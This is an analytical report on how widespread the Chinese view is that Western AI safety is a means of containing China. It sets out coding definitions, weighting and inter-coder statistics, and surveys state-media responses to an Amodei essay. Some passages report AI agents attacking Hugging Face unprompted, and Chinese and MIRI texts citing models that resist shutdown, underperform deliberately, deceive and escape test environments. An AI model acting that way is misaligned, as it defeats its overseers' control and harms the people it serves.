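# How common is the view in Chinese commentary that Western AI safety is a means of containing China?

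## AI safety, containment and the people who comment on them in China

"AI safety" is the usual English term for work on keeping artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Some Chinese commentators distrust it. They think the warnings about dangerous AI and the rules proposed by American or European governments, companies and scientists serve to hold back China's technology. That interpretation is the containment reading. "Containment" was the American term during the Cold War for checking Soviet power, and Chinese officials now use its equivalent (遏制, *ezhi*) for what they believe Washington is doing to China. Other people in China, including some eminent scientists, fear advanced AI as much as any of their Western colleagues do.

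### One word for safety and security

Western debate about AI safety is mainly about two kinds of catastrophe. One is misuse, such as a terrorist group using a model to help make a pathogen or attack a power grid. The other is loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, points out that scientists disagree about whether and when such systems will arrive. Some people in AI policy regard speculative catastrophes as a distraction from present harms such as biased sentencing software. Since many people in the West also doubt the catastrophe, a Chinese writer's doubt alone is not a sign of suspicion towards the United States.

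Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". As DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains, it is also the second half of the Chinese terms for "national security" (国家安全) and "cybersecurity" (网络安全). In an official text about AI, it may mean protection against loss of control over AI systems, hacking, China's dependence on foreign technology or politically unwelcome chatbot output.

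Chinese regulation of AI began with content. In 2021 and 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which censors the internet and also regulates AI, issued rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes that required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations. Sheehan writes that the rules were meant to stop the spread of material that was politically sensitive or infringed citizens' economic and social rights. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, find the same focus in the 2023 rules for generative AI. Readers who see these evaluations translated as "safety assessments" may think they test a model's knowledge of bioweapons, but companies were mostly checking what their models wrote about politics. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, reports that the rules have since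 spread to the labelling of AI-generated content, to companion chatbots and, in early form, to AI agents. Political control is therefore no longer a fair summary of the rules as a whole.

*Anquan* is also a political term. Xi Jinping's standing instruction is to balance it against development, and Chinese policy advisers like to quote an old party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Anyone who takes this literally will see a foreign proposal to slow AI down as a threat to *anquan*, even if the people making it are sincere. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes and named it for both goals. It is called the China AI Safety and Development Association in English, but the Chinese name puts development first.

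### Grounds for suspicion

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, citing national security. It has also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American firms may not freely supply. The academy is one of the Chinese bodies that test AI models for safety, and Singer and colleagues warn that the listing could further hinder American contact with China's safety researchers.

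Thorbecke (2026), in the Bloomberg column *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, argues that Chinese officials who watched Washington justify blacklists and export controls on national security grounds now fear that AI safety will be the next justification. Her evidence is public signals, including a warning from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. This is a plausible inference about what officials think, but it is not based on interviews with them.

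The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI on 14 May 2024, in Geneva. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the Americans raised concerns over the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese government's website carried CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), in which the Chinese delegation objected to American "restrictions and repression" in the field. Each account left out the other side's complaint. Keaten and Chan (2024) reported both for the Associated Press in *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*.

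Official talks then lapsed for two years. They resumed in September 2026, and China's Ministry of Commerce described the new exchange on AI as part of the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same week, the two presidents agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Sheehan had argued in July that China must not be able to use any such dialogue to trade safety promises for looser chip controls. Safety and chip controls will be hard to keep separate now that trade negotiators are discussing AI.

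The other episode that raised suspicion was the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the American government hosted in San Francisco in November 2024. These institutes are government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Britain and the United States had announced the first two a year earlier. The network's mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) lists ten members, not including China. *US gathers allies to talk AI safety* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2024) described the guests as American allies. *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* (Elmgren and Guest), an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, says China was not invited.

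China's absence may have had an innocent explanation. At the time, it had no national institute and had not signed the statement in Seoul that May from which the network grew. But Kenya had not signed either, and neither Kenya nor Australia had an institute, yet both were invited. DigiChina lists deliberate exclusion as one of several possible explanations, along with bureaucratic delay in Beijing and fear of an embarrassing rebuff, and notes that individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings.

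Some Chinese writers did not present China's absence from the network as a slight. In *Can't leave China out of AI*, published in China Daily two weeks before the meeting, the academics Li and Li (2024) explain it as a deliberate step away from Western-centred rule-making. They end, though, by insisting that nobody may exclude China from setting global norms. The San Francisco meeting is good evidence that a group of governments built a safety body without China, but it is poor evidence of their reasons for doing so.

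### Signs of shared concern up to 2024

Sheehan's August 2024 article collected evidence that Chinese scientists and, more tentatively, Chinese leaders had come to share the fear of catastrophic AI. The scientists raised the concern first. In 2021 Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory and had led a Politburo study session on AI, co-wrote a paper about machines that improve themselves until they far surpass human intelligence. He and his co-authors argued that catastrophe was the default result without sufficient countermeasures. The same year, an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that called for AI to always stay under human control. The norms were soft law from a single ministry and did not show what the party leadership thought.

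In October 2023 Xi used nearly the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles that includes a call to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". A few weeks later China sent a vice-minister to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England and, with twenty-eight other parties, signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of the most advanced systems. Sheehan treats the signature as limited evidence of concern about those risks. The declaration imposed no new requirements, and Chinese officials had repeatedly said they worried about losing their place in international rule-making, so Beijing had reason to sign whether or not it shared the concern.

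The strongest text came in July 2024 from the Third Plenum, a meeting at which party leaders set economic and social policy for about five years. In the decision from that meeting, the party called on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", according to its English version. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", so Sheehan inferred the meaning from context. The clause appears in a passage on public security, after food and drug safety and the monitoring of biological hazards, while the decision covers AI-generated content in a separate section. He concludes that the party was referring to large-scale threats to public safety rather than censorship.

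The official commentary is less clear. An explainer that the party issued with the decision mentions employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but not AI escaping human control. An opinion piece in People's Daily called for research into "frontier safety technology", but Singer and colleagues identify its author as a Jiangsu provincial official, so it is weaker evidence of what the leadership meant.

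Evidence of this kind does not refute the containment reading, because a person can both fear runaway AI and distrust American proposals about it. In July 2026 remarks that Thorbecke quotes, Xi again called for human control of AI and opposed "overstretching the national security concept".

### Who comments, and whom they answer to

Every institution that comments on AI in China works under some supervision by the party-state. They differ in how direct it is.

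Ministries speak for the government. The delegation in Geneva is a fair guide to which of them deal with AI. It included the ministries of Foreign Affairs, Science and Technology, and Industry and Information Technology; the CAC; the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy; and the party's foreign affairs office. The Ministry of Commerce has also become involved through the trade talks.

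People's Daily is the official organ of the party's Central Committee. The People's Daily group also publishes Global Times, a more combative tabloid with Chinese and English editions. China Daily, which writes for foreigners, belongs to the party's propaganda department. State newspapers do not always print the state's opinion. China Daily ran the article by Li and Li with a note that the views were not necessarily its own. The subheading of Global Times' report on the Geneva talks, *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), attributed to experts the claim that "US hegemony" was undermining cooperation. It is unclear whether to count such a claim as the newspaper's view or the experts'.

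Two research bodies have especially close ties to the government. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is a think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) is the state's main social science research body and answers to the State Council, China's cabinet. CASS is easily confused with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the natural sciences academy that employs Zeng Yi, one of the most outspoken Chinese voices on the risk of human extinction from AI.

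Universities have more freedom to comment, though their presidents are generally party officials. The most important university in this debate is Tsinghua, in Beijing. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, leads its Center for International Security and Strategy. Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, runs its Institute for AI International Governance. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, heads its College of AI. Yao and Xue have both signed international warnings about extreme risks.

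Their opinions carry weight because, as Sheehan notes, academics in China advise the government on AI policy, while company executives mostly stay out of public debate. But Singer and colleagues describe the circle around the new safety association, with Tsinghua at its centre, as a minority in a policy community concerned mainly with development and competitiveness. Foreigners who learn about Chinese opinion at international safety conferences hear mostly from this circle.

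Technology media such as 36Kr and QbitAI are commercial outlets that depend on readers and advertising and follow the industry closely. The state regulates them through the CAC's rules on online content, which also bind platforms such as Zhihu and WeChat. Zhihu is a question-and-answer site where mostly pseudonymous users write at length. WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, hosts public accounts that work like blogs. Their owners range from hobbyists to government departments, so one needs to know who runs an account before treating its posts as "online opinion". For example, the Foreign Ministry's department for North America used its own WeChat blog to publish China's account of the Geneva talks, as the newsletter Geopolitechs recorded.

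### Why the share matters

Thorbecke thinks that China no longer needs convincing that the risks are serious, and that the task now is to persuade its officials that AI safety is not a way of holding the country back. How hard that will be depends on how many people see AI safety as containment and what positions they hold.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the new dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing models before release. If nearly everyone who comments on AI in China sees Western AI safety as a means of containment, a proposal for such an exchange will be discredited from the start, and a Chinese scientist who supports it will take a political risk. Its sponsors would then do better to bring it through the United Nations, which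 Beijing prefers as a venue, or to let Chinese institutions propose it. If only a few outlets hold that view, the sponsors can use ordinary technical channels and either answer the outlets or ignore them.

Some proposals depend less on how common the view is. Sheehan recommends what he calls "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for its own reasons and the two exchange information without having to trust each other. Even then, someone in Beijing has to approve the exchange, and one suspicious ministry can block it even if many Zhihu users would welcome it.

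## What counts as a containment reading, and how to count it

Chinese writers who object to Western AI safety make different complaints. Some say that its supporters are lying about their reasons. Others say only that it would set China back, that nobody consulted China, or that America ignores its own advice. Counting all of these complaints as the containment reading gives a larger share than counting only the accusations of lying. The table separates five claims and gives an invented example of each.

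| Claim | What the writer asserts | Invented example | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive claim | The stated safety concern is a pretext, and holding China back is the real aim | "The Americans talk about runaway machines to frighten us out of the race." | Counts | Counts |
| Effect claim | A safety measure would hold China back, whatever its authors intend | "A worldwide cap on computing power would freeze our companies in second place, even if its authors mean well." | Does not count | Counts |
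| Exclusion claim | Others are writing the safety rules without China | "Western governments are drafting the tests our models will have to pass, and no Chinese expert is in the room." | Does not count | Counts |
| Double-standard claim | The United States asks of others a restraint it does not practise | "Washington preaches caution while its own companies release a stronger model every few weeks." | Does not count | Counts |
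| Conditional distrust | The risk is real, but cooperation cannot be sincere while technology restrictions last | "Uncontrolled AI threatens us all, but how can we trust a partner who offers safety talks and blocks our chips?" | Does not count | Does not count |

The broad definition includes the effect, exclusion and double-standard claims because all three present AI safety as working to China's disadvantage. It excludes conditional distrust because a writer who takes that position accepts that AI is dangerous and blames the chip restrictions for the lack of trust.

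The narrow definition leaves out writers who think the Americans are truly afraid but are also using that fear to constrain China. The broad one includes writers who only want China to have a say and have no theory about American intentions. It makes sense to report both figures as rough lower and upper bounds.

Recording the claims separately is also useful in practice because they call for different answers. An invitation would partly answer a complaint about exclusion. A safety measure can be redesigned if it would hurt Chinese companies more than others. But someone who believes that the whole concern is a lie may treat both the invitation and the redesign as part of the deception.

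### A hard case: Amodei's essay

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay that tests these definitions. In it he asked AI companies to slow down for safety and the American government to tighten chip curbs on China.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. First, AI has been advancing much faster since the summer, because AI systems now help build their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

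He proposes three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of development. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". He does not ask anyone to stop training models, and he says the United States would not lose its lead in AI through a coordinated slowdown.

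The passages on China are much blunter. Amodei warns that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" to the United States and the world, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes Amodei's request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wants Washington to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of data centres in other countries. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he wants to prevent unauthorised distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) by companies in authoritarian countries, and urges democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible".

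Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* quotes Amodei's forecast that the measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. The newspaper counted twelve mentions of China in the essay, but in one of them he writes that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

Amodei's chip proposal was stricter than American policy at the time. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* reports that the American government allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers, with a 25% surcharge, and blocked the newer Blackwell chips entirely. He had not softened his position by November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published that month, sums up the third step of his plan as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line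 on export controls", which presents safety cooperation and chip curbs as parts of one policy.

A Chinese critic who writes that Amodei wants to restrain China is therefore describing the essay correctly, and an admirer of Amodei could write the same thing. The critic makes a claim about motive only by also saying that the warnings about runaway AI are false and a cover for the policy on China. According to The Korea Times, a Global Times editorial made that claim when it said the essay was only "on the surface" about global AI security.

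The broad definition also counts too much if it treats chip curbs as a safety measure. Anyone who repeats the forecast in Amodei's essay would then be making an effect claim, as would Amodei himself, and even a neutral news summary of the essay would count as a containment reading. A better rule is to count effect claims about the slowdown, the evaluators and the safety standards, and to record remarks about the chip curbs separately.

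Chip curbs aside, it is unclear whom an AI slowdown would hurt. Donald Trump called the efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" and said they could let China overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, comes closer to the opposite view. It puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that they would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow so closely. They follow by means such as distillation, theft, and copying methods that American companies have already proved.

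Suppose these techniques are worth about six months of progress, and American companies hold new models back for an extra six months of safety testing. Chinese companies would then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. A Chinese writer who says that American release delays would slow Chinese companies down is making an effect claim, which is quite plausible on this analysis and requires no opinion about anyone's motives.

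### Is the motive claim true of Amodei?

Coders, who sort the texts into categories, do not have to decide whether a claim about motives is true. But readers will want to know whether the view being counted is a reasonable suspicion or a conspiracy theory, and there is some evidence for each.

Amodei has been open about how much China matters to him. In July 2026 he explained why Anthropic had not signed an industry letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Hindustan Times, he said his "primary concern" was that authoritarian governments would build stronger AI than America's and use it for permanent military superiority or deep repression. He called chip curbs the most efficient and direct way to block that threat, and also raised concerns about cyberattacks, biological attacks and AI alignment. Shultz (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself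 U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* that he told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China". His company also stands to gain. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow, and was preparing to go public.

On the other hand, Amodei published his aim, which a pretext is supposed to hide. He also committed Anthropic to the outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and by November the company had begun to work with them. In a separate policy paper, Anthropic says that its concern is the Chinese Communist Party and that it does not seek to undermine the interests of the Chinese people. This denial is weak evidence, since an insincere company would make it too. The commitment to evaluators is stronger evidence because it restricts Anthropic itself.

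On balance, the essay seems to be written by someone who fears both runaway AI and Chinese power. A critic who says this fits neither definition well. The critic does not call the safety concern a pretext, so the text does not meet the narrow definition. It meets the broad one only if the critic also makes one of the other claims, such as that the slowdown itself would hurt China. Coders should give such texts their own label, because many critics will respond this way to a proposal that combines safety with chip curbs.

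### Texts that look like containment readings

Accusations about money are the hardest of the remaining cases to classify. Global Times quotes Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who says that Amodei wants to restrict Chinese companies' access to American models to protect his own company's competitive advantage. She alleges an undeclared motive and a restraint on Chinese companies, but the alleged aim is profit. On a strict reading her remark does not count, because the motive claim requires that holding China back be the real aim. A coder who thinks that restraint for profit is still restraint would count it. This decision could greatly change the total in a study with many such remarks, so the researchers need to settle it in writing before they start.

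Critics can be harsh without making any claim about motive. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to letting the AI industry police itself. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) calls the argument about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks what a lead in AI even means, though he agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot stop while China continues. If a Chinese website translated either article, a coder looking for hostility to Amodei might mistake it for a containment reading.

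Doubting the danger of AI is not enough to count as a containment reading either. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes Chinese internet users who dismiss Amodei's talk of major risks as alarmist, and that dismissal alone fits none of the five claims.

Coders also need to check what a statement is about. Stan, citing Global Times, reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had called Amodei's essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. But Global Times dates the ministry's statement to the Wednesday before the essay appeared. The ministry was responding to American allegations that Chinese companies had distilled American models. A coder who relied on Stan's article would record the ministry as judging a safety proposal it had not mentioned. In the same statement, the ministry accused the United States of double standards, so the coder might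 also record a double-standard claim.

The speaker's identity is just as easy to get wrong. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping, when it came from the Global Times editorial. The mistake doesn't affect a simple count of texts, but in a study of what the Chinese leadership thinks, it would present a tabloid's opinion as the president's. A coder should therefore record who is speaking separately from where the words appeared, since a newspaper may be quoting an outside expert.

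Finally, one text can make several claims. Alberto also quotes a Global Times sentence saying that the plan's purpose is to curb China's AI development and exclude China from global AI governance. A coder should record that sentence as both a motive claim and an exclusion claim. The totals for the five claims may therefore exceed the number of texts, so a researcher who wants the broad share has to count each text once.

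### What "widespread" can mean

Even a researcher who classifies every text correctly must still decide what to count. Suppose the researcher collects 100 Chinese texts about Western AI safety and finds a containment reading in 18 of them. The figures are invented.

| Source | Texts | Texts with a containment reading | Share within the group | Share of all readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State media | 10 | 6 | 60% | 15% |
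| Analysts | 30 | 9 | 30% | 5% |
| Technology media | 60 | 3 | 5% | 80% |
| Total | 100 | 18 | 18% | 100% |

If each text counts equally, the share is 18%. That figure depends heavily on technology media, which published 60 of the 100 texts. If the researcher gives the three groups equal weight, the share is the average of 60%, 30% and 5%, or about 32%. If the researcher weights the groups by readership, the share is 0.15 × 60% + 0.05 × 30% + 0.80 × 5% = 14.5%. Newspapers could therefore use the same data to report that nearly a third of Chinese commentary sees AI safety as containment, or that about one in seven does.

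Authority is harder to quantify. Someone might give state media 60% of the weight because officials read and control them, analysts 30% because they advise the government, and technology media 10%. The share would then be 45.5%. Nobody can measure those weights, and a researcher who chose different ones could get a very different answer. Yet authority may matter most to a diplomat who needs Beijing's approval for a joint safety test. Readership is more useful to someone who wants to know what the Chinese public hears, although it measures only exposure, since people read plenty of articles they disagree with.

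Counting authors instead of texts can also change the result. If 20 analysts wrote the 30 analytical texts, and three of them wrote all nine containment texts, the reading appears in 30% of the texts but among only 15% of the authors. Reprints can change the result even more. If 40 websites carry one official commentary, a researcher may count it as one text or as 40. Counting it once is better for estimating how many writers hold the view, while counting every reprint is closer to what readers see.

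The sampling frame, the list or search from which the texts come, matters as much as the weights. If the researcher had collected 30 texts from state media and the rate there had stayed at 60%, there would be 30 containment readings in 120 texts. The overall share would rise from 18% to 25% even if opinion in China were the same. Searching for *anquan* and AI, without requiring a mention of the West, might instead add 100 articles about data leaks and chatbot content, none of which discusses American intentions. The share would then fall from 18% to 9%. Timing also matters, because a sample from the week after Amodei's essay would probably show more suspicion than one from a quiet month.

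For most purposes the shares within each group are more informative than any single total, and readers can weight them to suit their question. The size of each group also matters, since ten texts are a very small basis for a percentage. If the texts were a random sample of each group, six out of ten state-media texts would give a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 83% for the true share. Three out of 60 technology-media texts would give an interval of about 2% to 14%.

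### When two coders disagree

Someone has to read each text and decide whether it presents Western AI safety as a means of containing China. The usual check is to have two people code the same texts independently and compare their answers.

Suppose two readers go through the same 100 texts and each marks 10 as containment readings. Both mark the same five, each marks five that the other does not, and neither marks the remaining 85. They agree on 90 of the 100 texts, so their raw agreement is 90%.

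Nearly all of that agreement comes from texts that obviously do not qualify. Two people who each marked 10 of the 100 texts at random, without reading any, would agree on 82% of them by luck. The chance that both would mark a given text is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and the chance that both would leave it unmarked is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It takes the agreement that the coders achieved beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

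κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Content analysts often want at least 0.8, or about 0.67 for tentative conclusions, so 0.44 would suggest that the coders do not share an understanding of the category.

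The same raw agreement can give a much higher kappa if the category is common. Suppose each coder marks 50 texts out of 100, and 45 of those texts are the same. They again agree on 90 texts, but chance would now produce only 50% agreement, so kappa is 0.8. Some statisticians object that kappa therefore penalises coders for working on rare categories, and prefer to examine the disagreements directly. It is sensible to publish the full breakdown with the kappa so that readers can do the same.

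In the example with a kappa of 0.44, the share is 5% if a text counts only when both coders marked it, and 15%, three times as much, if one mark is enough. Comparing only the coders' totals would hide their disagreements, because both would report a share of 10%.

A loose definition distorts the estimate most where the reading is rare. If 50 of 1,000 technology media articles contain a motive claim, a careful coder might find 40 of them and wrongly mark 2% of the other 950, or 19 articles. The total would be 59, fairly close to the true 50. A second coder, who treats any article that says Amodei wants to restrain China as a motive claim, might also find 40 but wrongly mark 10% of the others, or 95 articles, for a total of 135. The reported share would rise from 5.9% to 13.5%, and about 70% of the articles in the higher count would be mistakes.

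Suppose the same two coders read 1,000 texts from state media, 600 of which contain the claim. If each finds 480 of those, the careful coder wrongly adds eight others and the loose one adds 40. Their totals are 488 and 520, so the loose definition barely changes the result. A study can therefore be fairly reliable about state media and almost useless about technology media, even though the same people coded both with the same rules.

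Coders can agree with each other and still be wrong. If two coders both marked every text containing the word *ezhi* ("containment"), their kappa would be 1, but their count would include articles about chip exports that never mention AI safety.

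## State media and official statements

Chinese state media responded to Amodei's essay within a day. Global Times published an editorial on Sunday, 13 September 2026. On Monday, Global Times published a news report quoting three Chinese experts, China Daily ran an editorial, and Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question about the essay at his regular press conference. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had published an essay on AI that weekend, which foreign news agencies covered along with these responses. Only the two editorials present Western AI safety as a means of containing China.

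| Text | Claims about Western AI safety | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Times editorial, 13 September | Motive, exclusion | Counts | Counts |
| China Daily editorial, 14 September | Motive (one of three alleged aims), exclusion | Counts if one aim among several is enough | Counts |
| Global Times news report, 14 September | Mostly a profit motive | Does not count on a strict reading | Does not count |
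| Foreign Ministry answer, 14 September | None | Does not count | Does not count |
| Chen Yixin's essay, 12 September | None, though he objects to technology restrictions | Does not count | Does not count |

### What the two editorials alleged

A Global Times editorial accused Amodei of a hidden agenda and cited three of his own measures as evidence, according to *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU.* (2026), a report in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. The measures were the chip curbs, the crackdown on distillation, and tighter security at AI companies to prevent the theft of model weights (a model's learned parameters). None of these is part of the slowdown or outside evaluation he proposed, so they do not show that his fear of runaway AI is insincere.

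The newspaper also charges that he wants to shut China out of global AI governance. That charge has less support, because under his plan a worldwide slowdown needs China's cooperation, as Global Times itself reported the next day. ABC Color's summary includes a more precise complaint, that he would "strangle" Chinese development first and negotiate a slowdown with Beijing once the gap had grown. This complaint is easier to defend, because he also wants a larger lead.

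NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* quotes the editorial writers' warning that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", so they did not call the danger imaginary. Their position is consistent, because someone can warn of a real danger for a dishonest reason.

China Daily called the essay, and the support that followed from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, "a coordinated play" with three aims. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* lists these as blunting China's AI advance, winning a favourable policy environment in the United States and keeping investors enthusiastic about American AI. On balance, the text belongs in the narrow count, because China Daily also described the whole affair as "a response to Chinese competition". A strict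 coder might hesitate to record a motive claim, since only the first aim concerns China.

The newspaper's case for coordination is weak. Altman and Musk endorsed the essay after Amodei had published it, and public agreement between competitors does not show that they planned it together. The exclusion claim is clearer. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* quotes China Daily comparing the three companies to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. But the same editorial recommended the planned talks with Washington as an opportunity for "practical engagement" on AI safety.

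The experts in Global Times' news report were more restrained than its editorial. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said technology companies have strong short-term incentives to make AI sound more dangerous than it is, because a company that investors and officials regard as "strategic infrastructure" is worth more. He also said people should take the long-term risks seriously. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms policy commentator, came closest to the containment view, saying that Amodei's position reflected the views of American officials who want to contain China's AI. But he was talking about the proposed restrictions and did not say that the fear of AI was false.

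Much of the suspicion in that report came from abroad. Global Times cited the BBC for the opinion that the essay was "less about safety than about consolidating control over AI technology", and The Atlantic for the observation that sceptics regard such warnings as marketing. A later Global Times article, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), again named market dominance as the ulterior motive. It argued that companies buying more computing power and preparing to go public could not be serious about slowing down. Many Americans make the same accusation, so a study that counted every instance as a claim about containing China would also find that claim throughout the American press.

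### What Guo and Chen said

Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He did not say why Amodei was spreading fear or which fear he meant. The AP interpreted his remark as a rejection of the warnings about China in another version of the story, The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development*, but it could also cover the warnings about runaway AI. Either way, he made no claim about a pretext, the effect of a slowdown or China's exclusion.

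The wording was also close to routine. On 23 July another ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, had been asked about an American official's claim that the Chinese company Moonshot had stolen from an Anthropic model. He replied that politicising technology would only stifle progress in AI and "serve no one's interests" (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026, *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*, Global Times). The ministry used nearly the same phrase for an accusation of theft as it later did for a proposal to slow AI down, so the phrase is weak evidence of its view of AI safety.

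Chen's essay was almost certainly not a reply to Amodei, because it appeared in the journal China Cybersecurity and on social media no later than the day Amodei published, and Chen must have written it earlier. According to Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026), a Bulgarian version of a Newsweek article, Chen listed six risks: threats to political security, attacks on critical infrastructure, the theft of sensitive data by foreign intelligence services, restrictions on technology exports, challenges to social control and the use of AI in war.

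Official Chinese lists of security concerns usually begin with political security, whatever the subject, so its first place in Chen's list, which Newsweek emphasized, is weak evidence that Chen worries less about the other five. The export restrictions are more interesting because, under the broad meaning of *anquan*, American technology policy is itself one of the AI risks that China must guard against. The Korea Times reports that Chen accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hinder other countries' innovation.

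Chen was complaining about containment, but his remarks do not count as an example of the view this report examines because he did not say that anyone was using AI safety to contain China. He treated the danger of American AI as real. According to a Reuters report, available in Romanian as HotNews.ro's *China a făcut deja pregătiri inițiale pentru scenariul scăpării AI*, he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. Chen, who heads China's main intelligence service, evidently believes Anthropic's warnings that such models are good at hacking.

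### The standards committee's framework

On the day of Guo's remarks and China Daily's editorial, the Chinese standards committee TC260 issued *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which contains a warning much like one of Amodei's. TC260 sets cybersecurity standards for the Standardisation Administration of China and drafted the framework under the guidance of the CAC, the internet regulator.

TC260 wrote that AI was trending towards "recursive self-improvement", the process that Amodei had given as his first reason for slowing down. It said that the possibility of the technology developing beyond human anticipation and control "demands attention and vigilance". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that the committee listed disobedience and deception among the risks of AI models and discussed reports of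 models resisting shutdown, deliberately underperforming in tests and escaping from test environments. MIRI is an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Its memo is useful for the wording of Chinese statements, but it is a collection of encouraging ones, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

The committee had already raised its concern in the first edition, published in September 2024, so it did not recently take the idea from Amodei. HotNews.ro quotes that edition's warning that nobody could rule out a future AI that acquires resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power. The second edition, published in September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to Enikos.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη εκτός ελέγχου*, a Greek version of the Reuters report. An expert commentary on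 the CAC's website later explained that the purpose was to address risks to human survival and development. The CAC had also announced five areas of AI risk at the start of September 2026, according to the headline of China News Service's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026).

The Chinese state was therefore warning of a loss of control while its newspapers attacked Amodei, an American, for the same warning. The newspapers may have objected more to Amodei and his policy on China than to his account of the risk. The state's own warning would be harder to explain if Chinese officials regarded the risk itself as an American invention.

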